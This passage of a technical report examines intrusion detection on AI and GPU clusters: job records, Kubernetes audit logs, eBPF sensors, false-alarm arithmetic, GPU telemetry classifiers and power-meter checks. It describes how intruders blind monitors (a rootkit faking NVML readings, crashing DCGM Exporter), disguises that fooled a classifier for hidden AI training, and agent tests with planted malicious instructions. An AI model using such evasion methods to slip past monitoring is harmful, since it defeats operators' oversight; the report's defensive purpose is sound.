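|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | 5 September 2023 | By 26 March 2024 | Job histories on open dashboards, read by Oligo Security | Campaign: 203 days |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Possibly September 2024 | Early November 2025 | Malicious jobs on exposed clusters, found by Lumelsky and Elbaz | Campaign: perhaps 14 months; one shell open for 22 hours |
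| ComfyUI servers | About 11 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | The attackers' open directory, found by Censys | Campaign: at least four weeks |
| GFN.am | 20 March 2026 | Nearly two months later | Unclear | Dwell time: nearly two months |
| LiteLLM package | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | A crash in a code editor | First symptom to public warning: 72 minutes |
| PoeLLM | 13 April 2026 | Early June 2026 | A hijacked device that began scanning, seen by Lumen | Campaign: 177 days up to publication |
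| Hugging Face, attacked by AI agents | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement | Attack: 11 to 13 July |
| NVIDIA Brev | 4 October 2026 | By 4 November 2026 | Unclear | Recorded activity: 16 days |
| Northflank | October 2026 | October 2026 | An alert from Wiz | Alert to review: one minute |
| Railway | 20 October 2026 | By 21 October 2026 | Unclear | Dwell and containment time together: about 26 hours |
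| Fireworks AI | 24 October 2026 | 24 October 2026 | Suspicious activity that the company noticed | Dwell time: less than a day |
| Chainstack | 26 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | The company's own detection | Dwell time: five days |
| Rackspace Spot | 17 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | A customer's report | Dwell time: about a day |

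## Detection from job records, containers and host behaviour

Oligo's researchers found the ShadowRay intruders in job histories that the victims could have read themselves. Cluster owners also have records that outsiders rarely see, such as logs of Kubernetes requests and of program activity on each machine. An intruder might steal the chemist's password and use her account to submit a job that searches for keys and then mines cryptocurrency. Each step would leave traces in a different record, so the university would have several chances to notice.

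Software that searches these records applies signature rules, behavioural rules or learned baselines. A signature rule matches something that defenders already know to be malicious, such as the fingerprint of a mining program. A specific signature rarely raises false alarms, but a small change to the program can defeat it. For example, the malware that Akamai caught, a backdoor that also installs a miner, was compressed, so a search of the file for known text could fail until someone unpacked it. A behavioural rule describes what intruders do, whatever program they use, such as making a web server start a command shell. A learned baseline is a statistical model of normal activity built from old records, and the software flags whatever departs from it. This can catch unfamiliar attacks, but it also flags legitimate research that differs from past work.

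### Job records

Slurm's records identify a job's owner but contain little about the program. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem on LUMI, a European supercomputer with about 12,000 GPUs. Operators generally know only the names of the job and its program file, and users can change both. For a Python job, the file name is only the name of the Python interpreter. AI training jobs are mostly written in Python, so a miner started from a Python script could look the same as the chemist's model.

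SIREN records the libraries a program loads and computes a fuzzy hash of its file. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely if one bit of the file changes, a fuzzy hash changes only a little, so software can score the similarity of two programs from 0 to 100. An operator could flag any job whose program closely resembles a known miner, even if someone has renamed or recompiled the miner.

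Between December 2024 and March 2025, SIREN collected data on 13,448 jobs and 2.3 million processes from 12 volunteers. The trial showed that the method can recognise repeated runs of the same software. It didn't measure how often SIREN detects intruders, because the data came only from volunteers. SIREN also can't attach to programs that contain their own copies of all their libraries.

A simpler rule, which needs only the standard job record, flags any account that suddenly requests far more GPUs than it ever has. This would catch a miner who requested that many on the chemist's account, but it would also flag the chemist when she starts a larger project. Job records miss attacks that bypass the scheduler, such as malicious messages between inference servers.

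### The Kubernetes audit log

On a Kubernetes cluster, the intruder's next traces may be in the audit log. It records requests to the Kubernetes interface, including who made them, when, and whether Kubernetes allowed them. A useful rule raises an alert when a program's account reads a stored secret for the first time.

Installing new software triggers the same rule. In *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (Franzil, Armani and colleagues, 2025), installing Prometheus, a common monitoring program, produced at least 1,300 lines of audit log. The researchers fed these lines to Falco, a free security tool, which returned 389 lines of its own, most of them about new components starting up and reading secrets. None of this activity was malicious, but Falco checks the log line by line, so it couldn't connect the reads to the installation that caused them.

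On a three-node test cluster, even a routine request for Kubernetes to keep copies of a program running produced an average of 16 further log lines, often with nothing to link them to the original request. Franzil and colleagues built software that groups each request with the events it causes. An analyst could then dismiss the Prometheus installation once instead of hundreds of times. However, even correct grouping does not identify which groups are malicious.

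*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) proposes checking audit events against a formal model of how the cluster should keep its users apart. Such a check could catch an intruder who uses the chemist's account to reach another department's data, but it would miss one who stays within her group's area.

The audit log also doesn't show what a program does inside its container. A Ray job that runs in existing pods may leave no entry, because Ray has its own job-submission interface. Runtime sensors concentrate on behaviour inside containers and not on requests to Kubernetes, as *KubeFence* (2025) points out, so a cluster needs both the audit log and runtime sensors.

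### Runtime sensors in the kernel

A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, connect to another machine or start another program. Falco and Tetragon, another free tool, monitor these calls through eBPF, a Linux technology that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* where these programs can attach. Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel where a sensor can record an event after it has happened. Kprobes allow similar recording at almost any kernel routine. Neither can stop an operation. To do that, the sensor has to use a security hook, which runs before the kernel completes a sensitive operation and can refuse it.

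Galletta also gives an example of a behavioural rule, which applies when a process reads an SSH key, connects to another machine's SSH port and then starts a new program. Many legitimate services take one of these steps, but the whole sequence suggests lateral movement. According to Galletta, Falco needs other software to connect the steps, and Tetragon can't base a decision on earlier events. His own tool records the first two steps and can kill the process at the third. His guarantees assume that the intruder doesn't try to evade the rule, for instance by dividing the steps among several processes.

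Some operators of AI clusters already use these tools. On the National Research Platform, which has over 1,400 GPUs across more than 70 sites, cryptocurrency miners ran through users' unsecured JupyterHub services, which let people run code from a browser. The operators first relied on alerts about overloaded machines, but legitimate work often caused the overload. They then adopted Falco, which records each program's command, parent process and container. Weitzel, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *The National Research Platform*, say this made the operators much better at identifying miners quickly, but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or dwell times.

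The best measurements come from a related problem, the security of AI agents. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and uses tools) working inside a container. In some sessions they had planted malicious instructions or tampered with the tools. They then applied the default Falco rules that could be run on the data they had recorded.

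At least one Falco rule fired in every session, malicious or harmless. Falco's default rules suit a server that runs for months and rarely starts a shell or writes hidden temporary files, but the agent did both as part of its normal work. Research jobs probably set off many of the same rules. A few rules were more selective. For example, connections to unusual network ports occurred in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones.

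Detectors trained on the recordings did much better. On 1,871 sessions involving tool packages, three of these detectors caught 82% to 86% of attacks while flagging at most 1% of the other sessions. Two of the three also used the agent's conversation and tool records. These figures may be optimistic, because King and colleagues set the thresholds on the same sessions they used for scoring. A signature scanner from Cisco, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious phrases, caught 15.9% of the same attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions. It missed reworded instructions and tools whose behaviour had changed while their descriptions stayed the same.

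Reported results tend to be better in smaller tests. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a container sensor that blocked every attack its designers tried, including a reverse shell, with one false alarm from a harmless diagnostic script. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), Li, Niu and colleagues tested a sensor for AI agents on supercomputers. It raises an alert when an agent goes beyond its assigned task, for example by opening another project's files. It caught each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically within about half a second, and raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions. With so few harmless actions, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

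Learned baselines also become less accurate when normal activity changes. *CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on system calls from cloud software and tested them on 20 attack scenarios. When the applications, software versions or cloud architecture changed, the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by an average of 17% and by as much as 34%. Retraining on newer data recovered part of the loss, but someone has to check that data first, or the model may learn to treat an intruder as normal. AI clusters get new packages all the time, so the checking and retraining would have to continue indefinitely.

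### Files and credentials

The intruder's job looks for keys before it starts mining. A runtime sensor can record which program opens which file, so an operator could list the programs that need a credential file and raise an alert when any other program opens it. The list has to be precise. In King and colleagues' test, Falco's general rule about sensitive files fired in every harmless session, partly because ordinary programs read the system's list of users.

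Decoys avoid much of this problem. *Koney* (2025) describes software that puts fake credentials into Kubernetes applications and has Tetragon report any attempt to read them. No legitimate program needs a fake key, so a single read is suspicious. However, a backup program that copies every file could also set off the alert, and a decoy won't detect an intruder who goes straight to a real key.

Some credentials aren't stored in files. The pod in the 86-second intrusion, for example, obtained its credentials through an ordinary-looking network call. Sharma and Sedai conclude that detection has to happen before a malicious package or model reaches the pod. Almost every production system they analysed loads model files without scanning them. The evidence on this kind of theft comes from a vendor and includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

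### Logs copied to another machine

An intruder with administrator rights can delete evidence of the intrusion. Sangfor's *The Parasite in the Server Room* describes a Linux miner that erased system, security and login logs and installed a kernel rootkit. The host's intrusion sensors and administrators' tools then showed nothing wrong. Sangfor sells security products, and its account covers only one compromise. It shows that this can happen, but not how often.

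Group-IB, another security company, reported a mining campaign from May 2026 in which intruders misused the Linux login component to confuse investigators. The miner also deleted its own file but kept running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts*, Group-IB recommended copying logs elsewhere immediately, as Mandiant did, and also examining the memory of suspect machines.

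With a second copy, an administrator can check whether the log server has entries that are missing from the worker. If it does, and the worker hasn't discarded old entries, someone probably deleted them. Entries missing from the server are a less reliable sign of tampering, because messages also get lost by accident. About 0.02% of the jobs in SIREN's trial had missing data for this reason, which would be about two jobs a day on a cluster that runs 10,000 a day.

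Tamper-evident logs make alterations detectable without a full comparison. Li and colleagues' tool links log entries in a cryptographic chain, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents an eBPF version and reports that it is practical even under high load. These logs can reveal a change but can't restore what was lost. If the intruder controls the sensor, both the chain and the outside copy will preserve false entries.

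### Three thousand false alarms for one intruder

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day, and one job a month is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a 30-day month, it will almost certainly flag the malicious job, along with about 3,000 harmless ones. That is about 100 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst more than eight hours to check at five minutes each.

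Here, an alarm from a 99% accurate detector has about a one in 3,000 chance of being right, because harmless jobs are so much more common than malicious ones. People tend to assume that such an alarm is probably right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), a paper on recognising supercomputer programs by their power use, warns that anomaly detection on host and network data can suffer badly from this fallacy.

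The problem is harder to see in laboratory tests because they include many attacks. In King and colleagues' comparison, 731 of the 1,871 sessions were malicious. The best detector at the 1% limit caught about 630 of them and raised 10 false alarms. At the same rates on the imagined cluster, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Catching 100% of malicious jobs instead of 99% would make almost no difference to the analyst. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 30 false alarms a month, or one a day, which a person can investigate properly. But a test would need to run about 30,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm to support a claim of that rate, and Li and colleagues' test had only 42 actions.

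Whether a false-alarm rate is measured per event or per session also matters. The agent sessions averaged about 3,500 recorded events each, so a rule that misfired on 1% of events would raise about 35 false alarms in an ordinary session.

The 3,000 alarms probably have far fewer causes, since one researcher's odd program may trigger the same rule every day. An exception for that program would remove all of its alarms, but an intruder could then use the program to avoid detection. The university could instead require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If each wrongly flagged 1% of jobs and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would wrongly flag 0.01% and still catch 98% of malicious jobs. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because a new research program may trigger both.

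### From a daily chance of discovery to dwell time

A simple model relates dwell time to the daily chance of detection. Suppose the university has a 5% chance of discovering an intrusion on each day the intruder is present. The chance that the intrusion remains undiscovered after *n* days is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below one half on day 14, so the median dwell time is about 14 days.

Now the university adds an independent sensor that has a 10% chance of detecting the intruder each day. The intruder's daily chance of escaping both falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the median time to detection falls to about five days.

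These are the chances that a person discovers the intrusion, not that a sensor raises an alert. If a sensor correctly raises one alert on half of all days and staff investigate one alert in ten, the daily chance of discovery is only 5%. A new sensor can therefore lengthen dwell time if staff spend time on its false alarms instead of on alerts from a better sensor.

The model's 14 days match Mandiant's median for 2025 only because the daily chance of detection was set at 5%. If every intruder faced that chance, fewer than one intrusion in 10,000 would last six months, but 11.6% of those Mandiant investigated did. The daily chance must vary a lot between intrusions, with some intruders easy to notice and others almost impossible. An extra sensor is most valuable if it can detect intruders whom the existing ones would hardly ever catch.

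### Why sensors on one machine fail together

The fall from 14 days to five depends on the sensors being independent. Two sensors on the same worker usually aren't, because both rely on its kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can blind both at once, and can also falsify GPU readings taken on that machine. Galletta's guarantees require an intact kernel, King and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor, and Li and colleagues assume an attacker who starts without administrator rights. Their results therefore don't apply to an intruder who has already taken over the machine.

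To see how much this matters, suppose intruders immediately blind every sensor on the host in 40% of intrusions. The 40% is invented, and the daily chances are the same as before.

| Sensors | Day by which half of intrusions are discovered | Still undiscovered after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor (5%), never blinded | 14 | 21% |
| Two independent sensors (5% and 10%), never blinded | 5 | 1% |
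| Both sensors on the host, blinded in 40% of intrusions | 12 | 41% |
| The 5% sensor on the host, blinded in 40% of intrusions; the 10% sensor elsewhere | 6 | 2% |

Moving the better sensor off the host halves the median time to detection and nearly eliminates long intrusions. Two sensors can also fail together without tampering, for example if both use the same list of known miners and so miss a new one.

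Installing a kernel rootkit is risky for the intruder. Elastic, which sells security software, points out that it has to match the exact kernel version, and that a mistake can crash the machine and expose the intruder. A routine kernel update can also break the rootkit. Unexplained crashes therefore deserve a security check, because an operator who treats every crash as a hardware fault will miss this clue.

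### Do sensors slow training or endanger it?

Supercomputer operators have long worried that security software will slow their machines. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) explains that a delay nobody would notice on a desktop computer can be catastrophic on a supercomputer, where small deviations can cascade. In a training job that spans many GPUs, one slow machine can hold up all the others. At the rental prices quoted earlier, losing 1% of a 2,048-GPU cluster's time would cost between $0.9 million and $2.2 million a year.

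The slowdown seems to depend heavily on the type of work. Li and colleagues found that their eBPF sensor added 24% to the running time of a program that only opened files and 28% to that of one that only read them. Real programs spend much less of their time on system calls. In simulations, the overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly compute and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data, though they describe these figures as trends, not measurements from a working cluster. A training job mostly computes, with bursts of reading and writing when it loads data or saves a copy of the model.

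Engineers who look for performance problems already run similar software on GPU machines. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj, 2025) reports that monitoring with eBPF on a machine with four A100 GPUs had a CPU overhead of 1.21% at 100 samples a second. The effect on training time could be smaller if the CPUs have spare capacity. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) reports that training runs on 8 to 64 GPUs took less than 4% longer when their timing was recorded. *ARGUS* (2026) describes continuous tracing in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, with a component inside every training process.

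Operators of very large clusters accept monitoring when it helps them find slow machines, which weakens the claim that sensors are unacceptable in principle. But these monitoring tools record performance, and none of the studies measured a security sensor on a large training job. An operator would have to test one on a few machines first.

eBPF is less likely to cause crashes than the objection suggests. The kernel checks each eBPF program before running it and rejects any that could loop forever or access memory they shouldn't. This protects the machine unless the checker has a bug. As a different precaution, SIREN sends its data without waiting for a reply, so a lost message or a broken log server doesn't stop the job.

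Automatic responses endanger research more than the sensors do. Li and colleagues' tool can slow a job, cut it off from storage, suspend it or end it through Slurm. On the imagined cluster, a detector that ended jobs automatically and had a 1% false-alarm rate would end 100 harmless jobs a day. It makes more sense to reserve automatic action for rules that almost never raise false alarms, such as one triggered when a decoy key is read, and to have a person review all other alerts.

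The objection hardly applies to job records and audit logs. The scheduler and Kubernetes produce them on management servers, so searching them uses no GPU time. They are the obvious place to start for a university that can't accept any slowdown.

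## Detection from GPU measurements, and what happens when they are falsified

GPU readings are almost as easy to collect as job records, and an intruder can't change them by renaming a program. A mining program submitted as a molecule model still draws the power that mining requires. But the software that reads a GPU normally runs on the same worker as the intruder's job, and the SANSAR intruders altered that software to hide their mining.

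### What NVML and DCGM report

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use nine readings that NVML provides on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016:

| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
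| Memory used | Amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Electrical power, in watts |
| Temperature | Temperature of the chip |
| Two clock speeds | How fast the processing units and the memory run |
| Two rates of bus traffic | Data the GPU sends to and receives from the rest of the server |

Administrators usually see these readings, and a list of the processes using each GPU, through nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the readings refresh tens of times a second. Rahman and Tajdari collected them once a second and measured no slowdown.

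DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), NVIDIA's monitoring software for clusters, adds separate readings for a chip's Tensor Cores (units that multiply matrices), high-precision arithmetic units, memory and interconnect. The utilisation figure is crude, and these readings partly make up for that. A GPU that is 100% busy while its Tensor Cores are idle probably isn't training a modern language model. It could be running a cryptocurrency miner or a chemist's simulation, so someone still has to look at the job.

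More detailed counters exist, but collecting them slows programs too much for everyday use. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme based on one of NVIDIA's profilers, a tool for finding out why a program is slow. The scheme added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* documentation, the tool can run on every GPU machine in a Kubernetes cluster and publishes the readings at a network address, where monitoring software such as Prometheus collects them. Prometheus usually stores them on a different machine, where an intruder on the GPU machine can't alter them.

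### How a classifier labels a workload

A single reading rarely identifies the program running on a GPU. A GPU at 100% utilisation and 300 watts could be training a model, mining cryptocurrency or rendering a film. A classifier, which is software that sorts examples into categories, uses how several readings change together.

Rahman and Tajdari cut their recordings into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. For each window, their software calculates summary figures such as the average power, how much the power varies, whether it rises and falls regularly, and how closely it follows memory use. A random forest then uses these figures to label the window. Each of its 400 decision trees sorts the window by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeds 250 watts. Combining the trees' results gives a probability that the GPU is training a model.

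Training is recognisable partly because it repeats the same cycle. The program runs data through the model (the forward pass), works backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For the same amount of text, training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference, which has only the forward pass. Someone hiding training can spread this energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

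The operator decides how high the probability must be before the software raises an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to set this threshold high to avoid accusing paying customers, and a regulator searching for secret training to set it low.

### Accuracy against plain and disguised training

Of the 1,404 runs in their collection, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activity, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining. The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, and totaled about 117 GPU-hours. The average run lasted less than three minutes, so the collection contains little about how a workload changes over days.

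On runs it had not seen, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If the 3.06% rate applies to single windows, as it seems to, one GPU on harmless work would produce about 176 false flags a day. An operator would then have to combine results from many windows before alerting anybody.

A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A classifier that a university trained on a few gaming cards would probably work poorly on its cluster.

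Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. They ran 421 training jobs over five rounds, disguising them with 20 families of methods, and retrained the classifier after each round.

| Test | Share of training detected |
|---|---|
| All runs in the collection | 98.9% |
| First disguises, before any retraining | 6–96% |
| Disguises that the classifier had already seen | 100% |
| New disguises, on average | 95.2% |
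| New disguises, designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% |

When a well-informed opponent used a disguise the classifier had not seen before, it missed between 13% and 57% of the training. Only one disguise reduced detection below 50%. Retraining the classifier always restored detection to 100%, but this requires examples of the disguise, which a cluster's owner would mostly get from intrusions already discovered. Disguises spread over several GPUs were the least effective. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of that training, because communication between GPUs also has a recognisable pattern.

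### What carries over to intrusions

This research is about whether a company could train a powerful AI model without its cloud provider or a government noticing. Mining counts as harmless in that setting, so the classifier is counted as correct when it labels a miner "not training". The 98.2% therefore doesn't measure how well the method detects miners.

An operator should be able to train the same kind of forest to detect mining, since mining differs physically from most research computing. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues detected covert mining from hardware performance counters. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners could escape detection by limiting their mining, but would earn less.

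The figures for disguised jobs are harder to apply to cryptocurrency miners, because those jobs were training runs made to look like something else, while a miner on an AI cluster would want to look like training. Nobody tested that disguise, which could be easier or harder to achieve.

The cluster's owner could also compare the label with the work they expect the GPU to be doing. If a GPU assigned to answer customers' requests is labeled "training", an intruder might be using it to build a model. Checking that jobs recorded as training also look like training works less well. At a university, many would not, since jobs like those in Sheinberg and colleagues' sample often barely use the GPU.

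None of this helps much against the theft of keys or model weights, which doesn't need the GPU.

### Six recordings from an L40S

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, treated mining as an attack. They recorded 20 measurements from the NVIDIA L40S, a GPU with a 350-watt power limit, ten times a second for five minutes in each of six conditions.

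| Condition | GPU utilisation | Power | Processor clock | Bus traffic sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 45 W | 0–1,755 MHz | – |
| Stand-in for training | 99.7% | 349 W | 1,478 MHz | – |
| Stand-in for inference | 0% | Under 90 W | 2,520 MHz | 627 KB/s |
| Stand-in for a miner | 0% | 87 W | 2,422 MHz | 41 KB/s |
| Copying data out of GPU memory | 0% | 34 W | 210 MHz | 603 KB/s |
| Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by reading it repeatedly | 100% | 237 W | 2,520 MHz | 752 KB/s |

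The averages separate all six conditions, and Benda and colleagues conclude that a high clock speed with 0% utilisation is characteristic of mining. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the simulated miner ran the same matrix multiplication as the training condition, on a different schedule. A real miner earns money by working the GPU hard, and would earn little if it drew only a quarter of the available power, as the simulated miner did. The readings would also fit a program that had reserved the GPU but was doing almost nothing, such as a researcher's notebook left open overnight.

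The bus traffic readings are also odd. In the copying condition, a program repeatedly moved one gigabyte from the GPU to the server's memory. At the recorded rate of 603 kilobytes a second, a single copy would have taken about 28 minutes, but the whole recording lasted five minutes. Either the counter missed most of the traffic or the units are wrong. An operator hoping to use this counter to detect the theft of weights should first test it with a transfer of known size.

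Benda and colleagues didn't measure how often a detector would miss a miner or raise a false alarm on this data. They seem to have made one recording per condition, which would be too few to estimate either rate. In their earlier attempts, on GPUs shared with other users, a supposedly idle card showed 99% utilisation because of somebody else's job.

The paper proposes a separate security chip, stacked on the GPU, that would take its own measurements even if the operating system were compromised. Its experiment instead collected data through NVML with an ordinary user's rights, so an intruder who controlled the host could have falsified all of it.

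### How the SANSAR intruders hid their mining

Intruders whom Elastic tracks as REF3364 used SANSAR, a toolkit for managing miners. According to The Hacker News's summary of Elastic's report, they got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the component that starts jobs on a machine.

The intruders first submitted jobs through Ray that ran nvidia-smi to list the available GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. Another job opened a reverse shell, and they added an SSH key so they could return. Up to this point, an administrator with a copy of Ray's job history could have found them. Many legitimate users also run nvidia-smi, so the outside connection is the better clue.

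After the intruders gained administrator rights, they installed a rootkit under a name that suggests temperature management. It hid chosen processes, files and network connections. They also added it to the boot image, the small system that Linux loads before its normal one, so restarting the machine didn't remove it. They built it with a standard Linux mechanism that rebuilds kernel modules for new kernels, so it might have kept working after a routine kernel update, which can break other rootkits.

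They also put a modified layer in front of NVML. Whenever nvidia-smi or a similar tool queried the GPU, the layer reported 0% utilisation, a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. It also filtered the list of processes. The administrator would have seen a cool GPU that nobody was using. The 0% reading in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign looked similar, but there is no evidence that anyone falsified it.

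These numbers aren't very convincing. Benda and colleagues' idle L40S drew 45 watts, so 100 to 200 watts at 0% utilisation would have looked wrong on that model, though idle power differs between models. Temperature is a better test because chips warm up and cool down gradually. The L40S took about two minutes to heat up by 36 degrees under full load. If the layer picks a new random value for every reading, the reported temperature will jump by several degrees from one second to the next, even on a GPU reported as idle. An operator could write a rule to detect such jumps in an afternoon. The rule would catch this version of the toolkit but probably not the next, because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, someone forging telemetry can also replay genuine readings from an earlier job.

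Old power readings could help date the intrusion. If Prometheus has stored months of the GPU's readings on another machine, they should show a change on the day the intruders installed the modified layer. The intruders would have first gained access no later than that day, and this estimate wouldn't depend on any log that the rootkit could edit.

To confirm the tampering, an administrator can compare the machine's NVML file with NVIDIA's original. She should do this from a clean system, for instance by starting the machine over the network or examining its disk on another computer. The rootkit may hide the altered file while the machine is running, and will load again if she restarts the machine from its own disk.

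The Hacker News dates the activity only to late October 2026, and Elastic published its findings in the second week of November, so the dwell time is unknown. The case shows that intruders now falsify GPU readings, but not how many extra days this kept them undetected.

### Crashing the monitor

An attacker who can't falsify the readings may still be able to stop them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter that lets outsiders do this without a password. Many simultaneous requests to the functions developers use to study the program's performance can use up its memory until it crashes. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2, and NVIDIA published a bulletin about it on 28 July 2026.

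About a quarter of the exposed servers that Lava found offered these functions to anyone, according to Help Net Security. Lava's researchers reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container, after first assuming that the servers' operators had made a mistake. They warned that the extra load could also slow training or inference on the same machine.

The exposed readings are useful to an intruder even without a crash. They include the exact model of each GPU and how heavily it is used, which helps a miner find expensive, little-used hardware. Lava counted more than 12,000 GPUs in its scans and estimated their value at $100 million.

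A crash is easier to notice than a false reading if someone has set an alert for missing data. Machines also stop reporting when administrators restart or upgrade them, so the alert would be more useful combined with a power meter. The meter would show that a machine is still running if it keeps drawing five kilowatts after its GPU readings stop.

Version 4.8.2 of DCGM Exporter fixes the flaw, and current versions leave the developer functions off by default. Lava also advises keeping the exporter off the public internet, but it isn't always clear who is responsible for that. Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, was associated with 71 of the exposed exporters. Its customers had installed all of them, and its security team could only contact those customers.

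### Readings from outside the host

An out-of-band measurement comes from equipment that the monitored host doesn't control. Clusters usually have some of this equipment already, but security staff may never look at its measurements.

| Source | Why an intruder on the worker can't simply falsify it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter in the rack | It has its own electronics and network connection | It may show only the total for several servers |
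| Management controller, a small separate computer inside the server | It runs its own software, even when the server is off | It has flaws of its own, and on many servers an administrator of the host can send it commands |
| Counters in a network switch | The switch counts the data passing through each port | They show how much data moved, but not what it was |
| Software and firmware verified at startup | Hardware checks each part before it runs | The check doesn't cover what an intruder does to the running system afterwards |

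The management controller is the least independent of these. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced an update to fix security problems in the controllers of DGX and HGX systems, the company's designs for large GPU servers. An operator who relies on the controller's readings has to update it like any other computer, and should keep the controller's network separate from the one jobs use.

Verification could make even readings from the worker trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari name three conditions: the monitoring program must read the counters from a source that the host can't tamper with, the GPU must sign the readings so that nobody can replace or replay them on the way, and the hardware must check the monitoring program itself when it starts. They write that their accuracy figures hold only if the counters are trustworthy. With SANSAR's version of NVML, their classifier would receive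 0% utilisation and random power values, and retraining it would not recover the real ones.

Their conditions are strict because their opponent may own the hardware. A hacked university is in a better position because it owns the hardware, wants to know the truth, and can install a meter or reinstall a machine at any time. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* is a funding page for a follow-up to a classifier of this kind. It gives the same reason for moving to physical sensors, which is that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries, and in any operating system running beside the workload, could let someone insert false readings.

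### Looking for 3.6 missing kilowatts

Suppose intruders mine on all eight GPUs of a university server. Each GPU draws 600 watts but reports 150, the middle of SANSAR's range, so together they draw 4.8 kilowatts and report 1.2. The administrator knows from experience that the rest of the server uses about 1.5 kilowatts. The power meter reads 6.3 kilowatts, so when she subtracts 1.2 and 1.5, about 3.6 kilowatts remain unexplained.

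She could notice this without any GPU readings if the scheduler has no job on that server, because an idle server shouldn't draw 6.3 kilowatts. This check needs only the job records and the power meter, neither of which is on the compromised worker.

It gets harder when the intruders use fewer GPUs. Her estimate for the rest of the server is never exact, because processors and fans use more power at some times than at others. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 150 watts for one server, and the errors of different servers are unrelated. For a rack of four servers with a single meter, the standard deviation is then √4 × 150 = 300 watts. If she sets the alarm at three standard deviations and checks once an hour, each meter will raise about one false alarm a month. The chance that one check detects the miner is:

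| GPUs used for mining | Unexplained power | Meter on the server (alarm at 450 W) | Meter on the rack (alarm at 900 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,600 W | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 900 W | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 450 W | 50% | 7% |

One mining GPU would usually escape a single check of a busy rack. But miners stay for days, and averaging 24 hourly checks would shrink independent errors from 300 to about 61 watts, making 450 unexplained watts obvious. Averaging doesn't reduce persistent errors, such as those from a slightly inaccurate meter or a storage unit added to the rack. A change in the unexplained power would be a better sign of mining than its absolute size.

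Rahman and Tajdari made a small comparison of this sort on a desktop computer. For 49 workloads, they checked the power that NVML reported against a smart plug at the wall, which tested whether unfalsified readings are accurate. None of these studies made the comparison on a rack with an intruder in it, so the 150-watt error is a guess that each operator would have to replace with measurements.

The comparison also can't detect mining unless the GPU measurements are falsified. If an intruder uses the chemist's account to submit a miner and leaves NVML alone, the 600 watts reported by the GPUs will match the meter reading, and the scheduler will show a job that accounts for the power use.

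### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tried to identify a GPU's workload from outside the computer. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and recorded the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so the measurement doesn't depend on the host's software.

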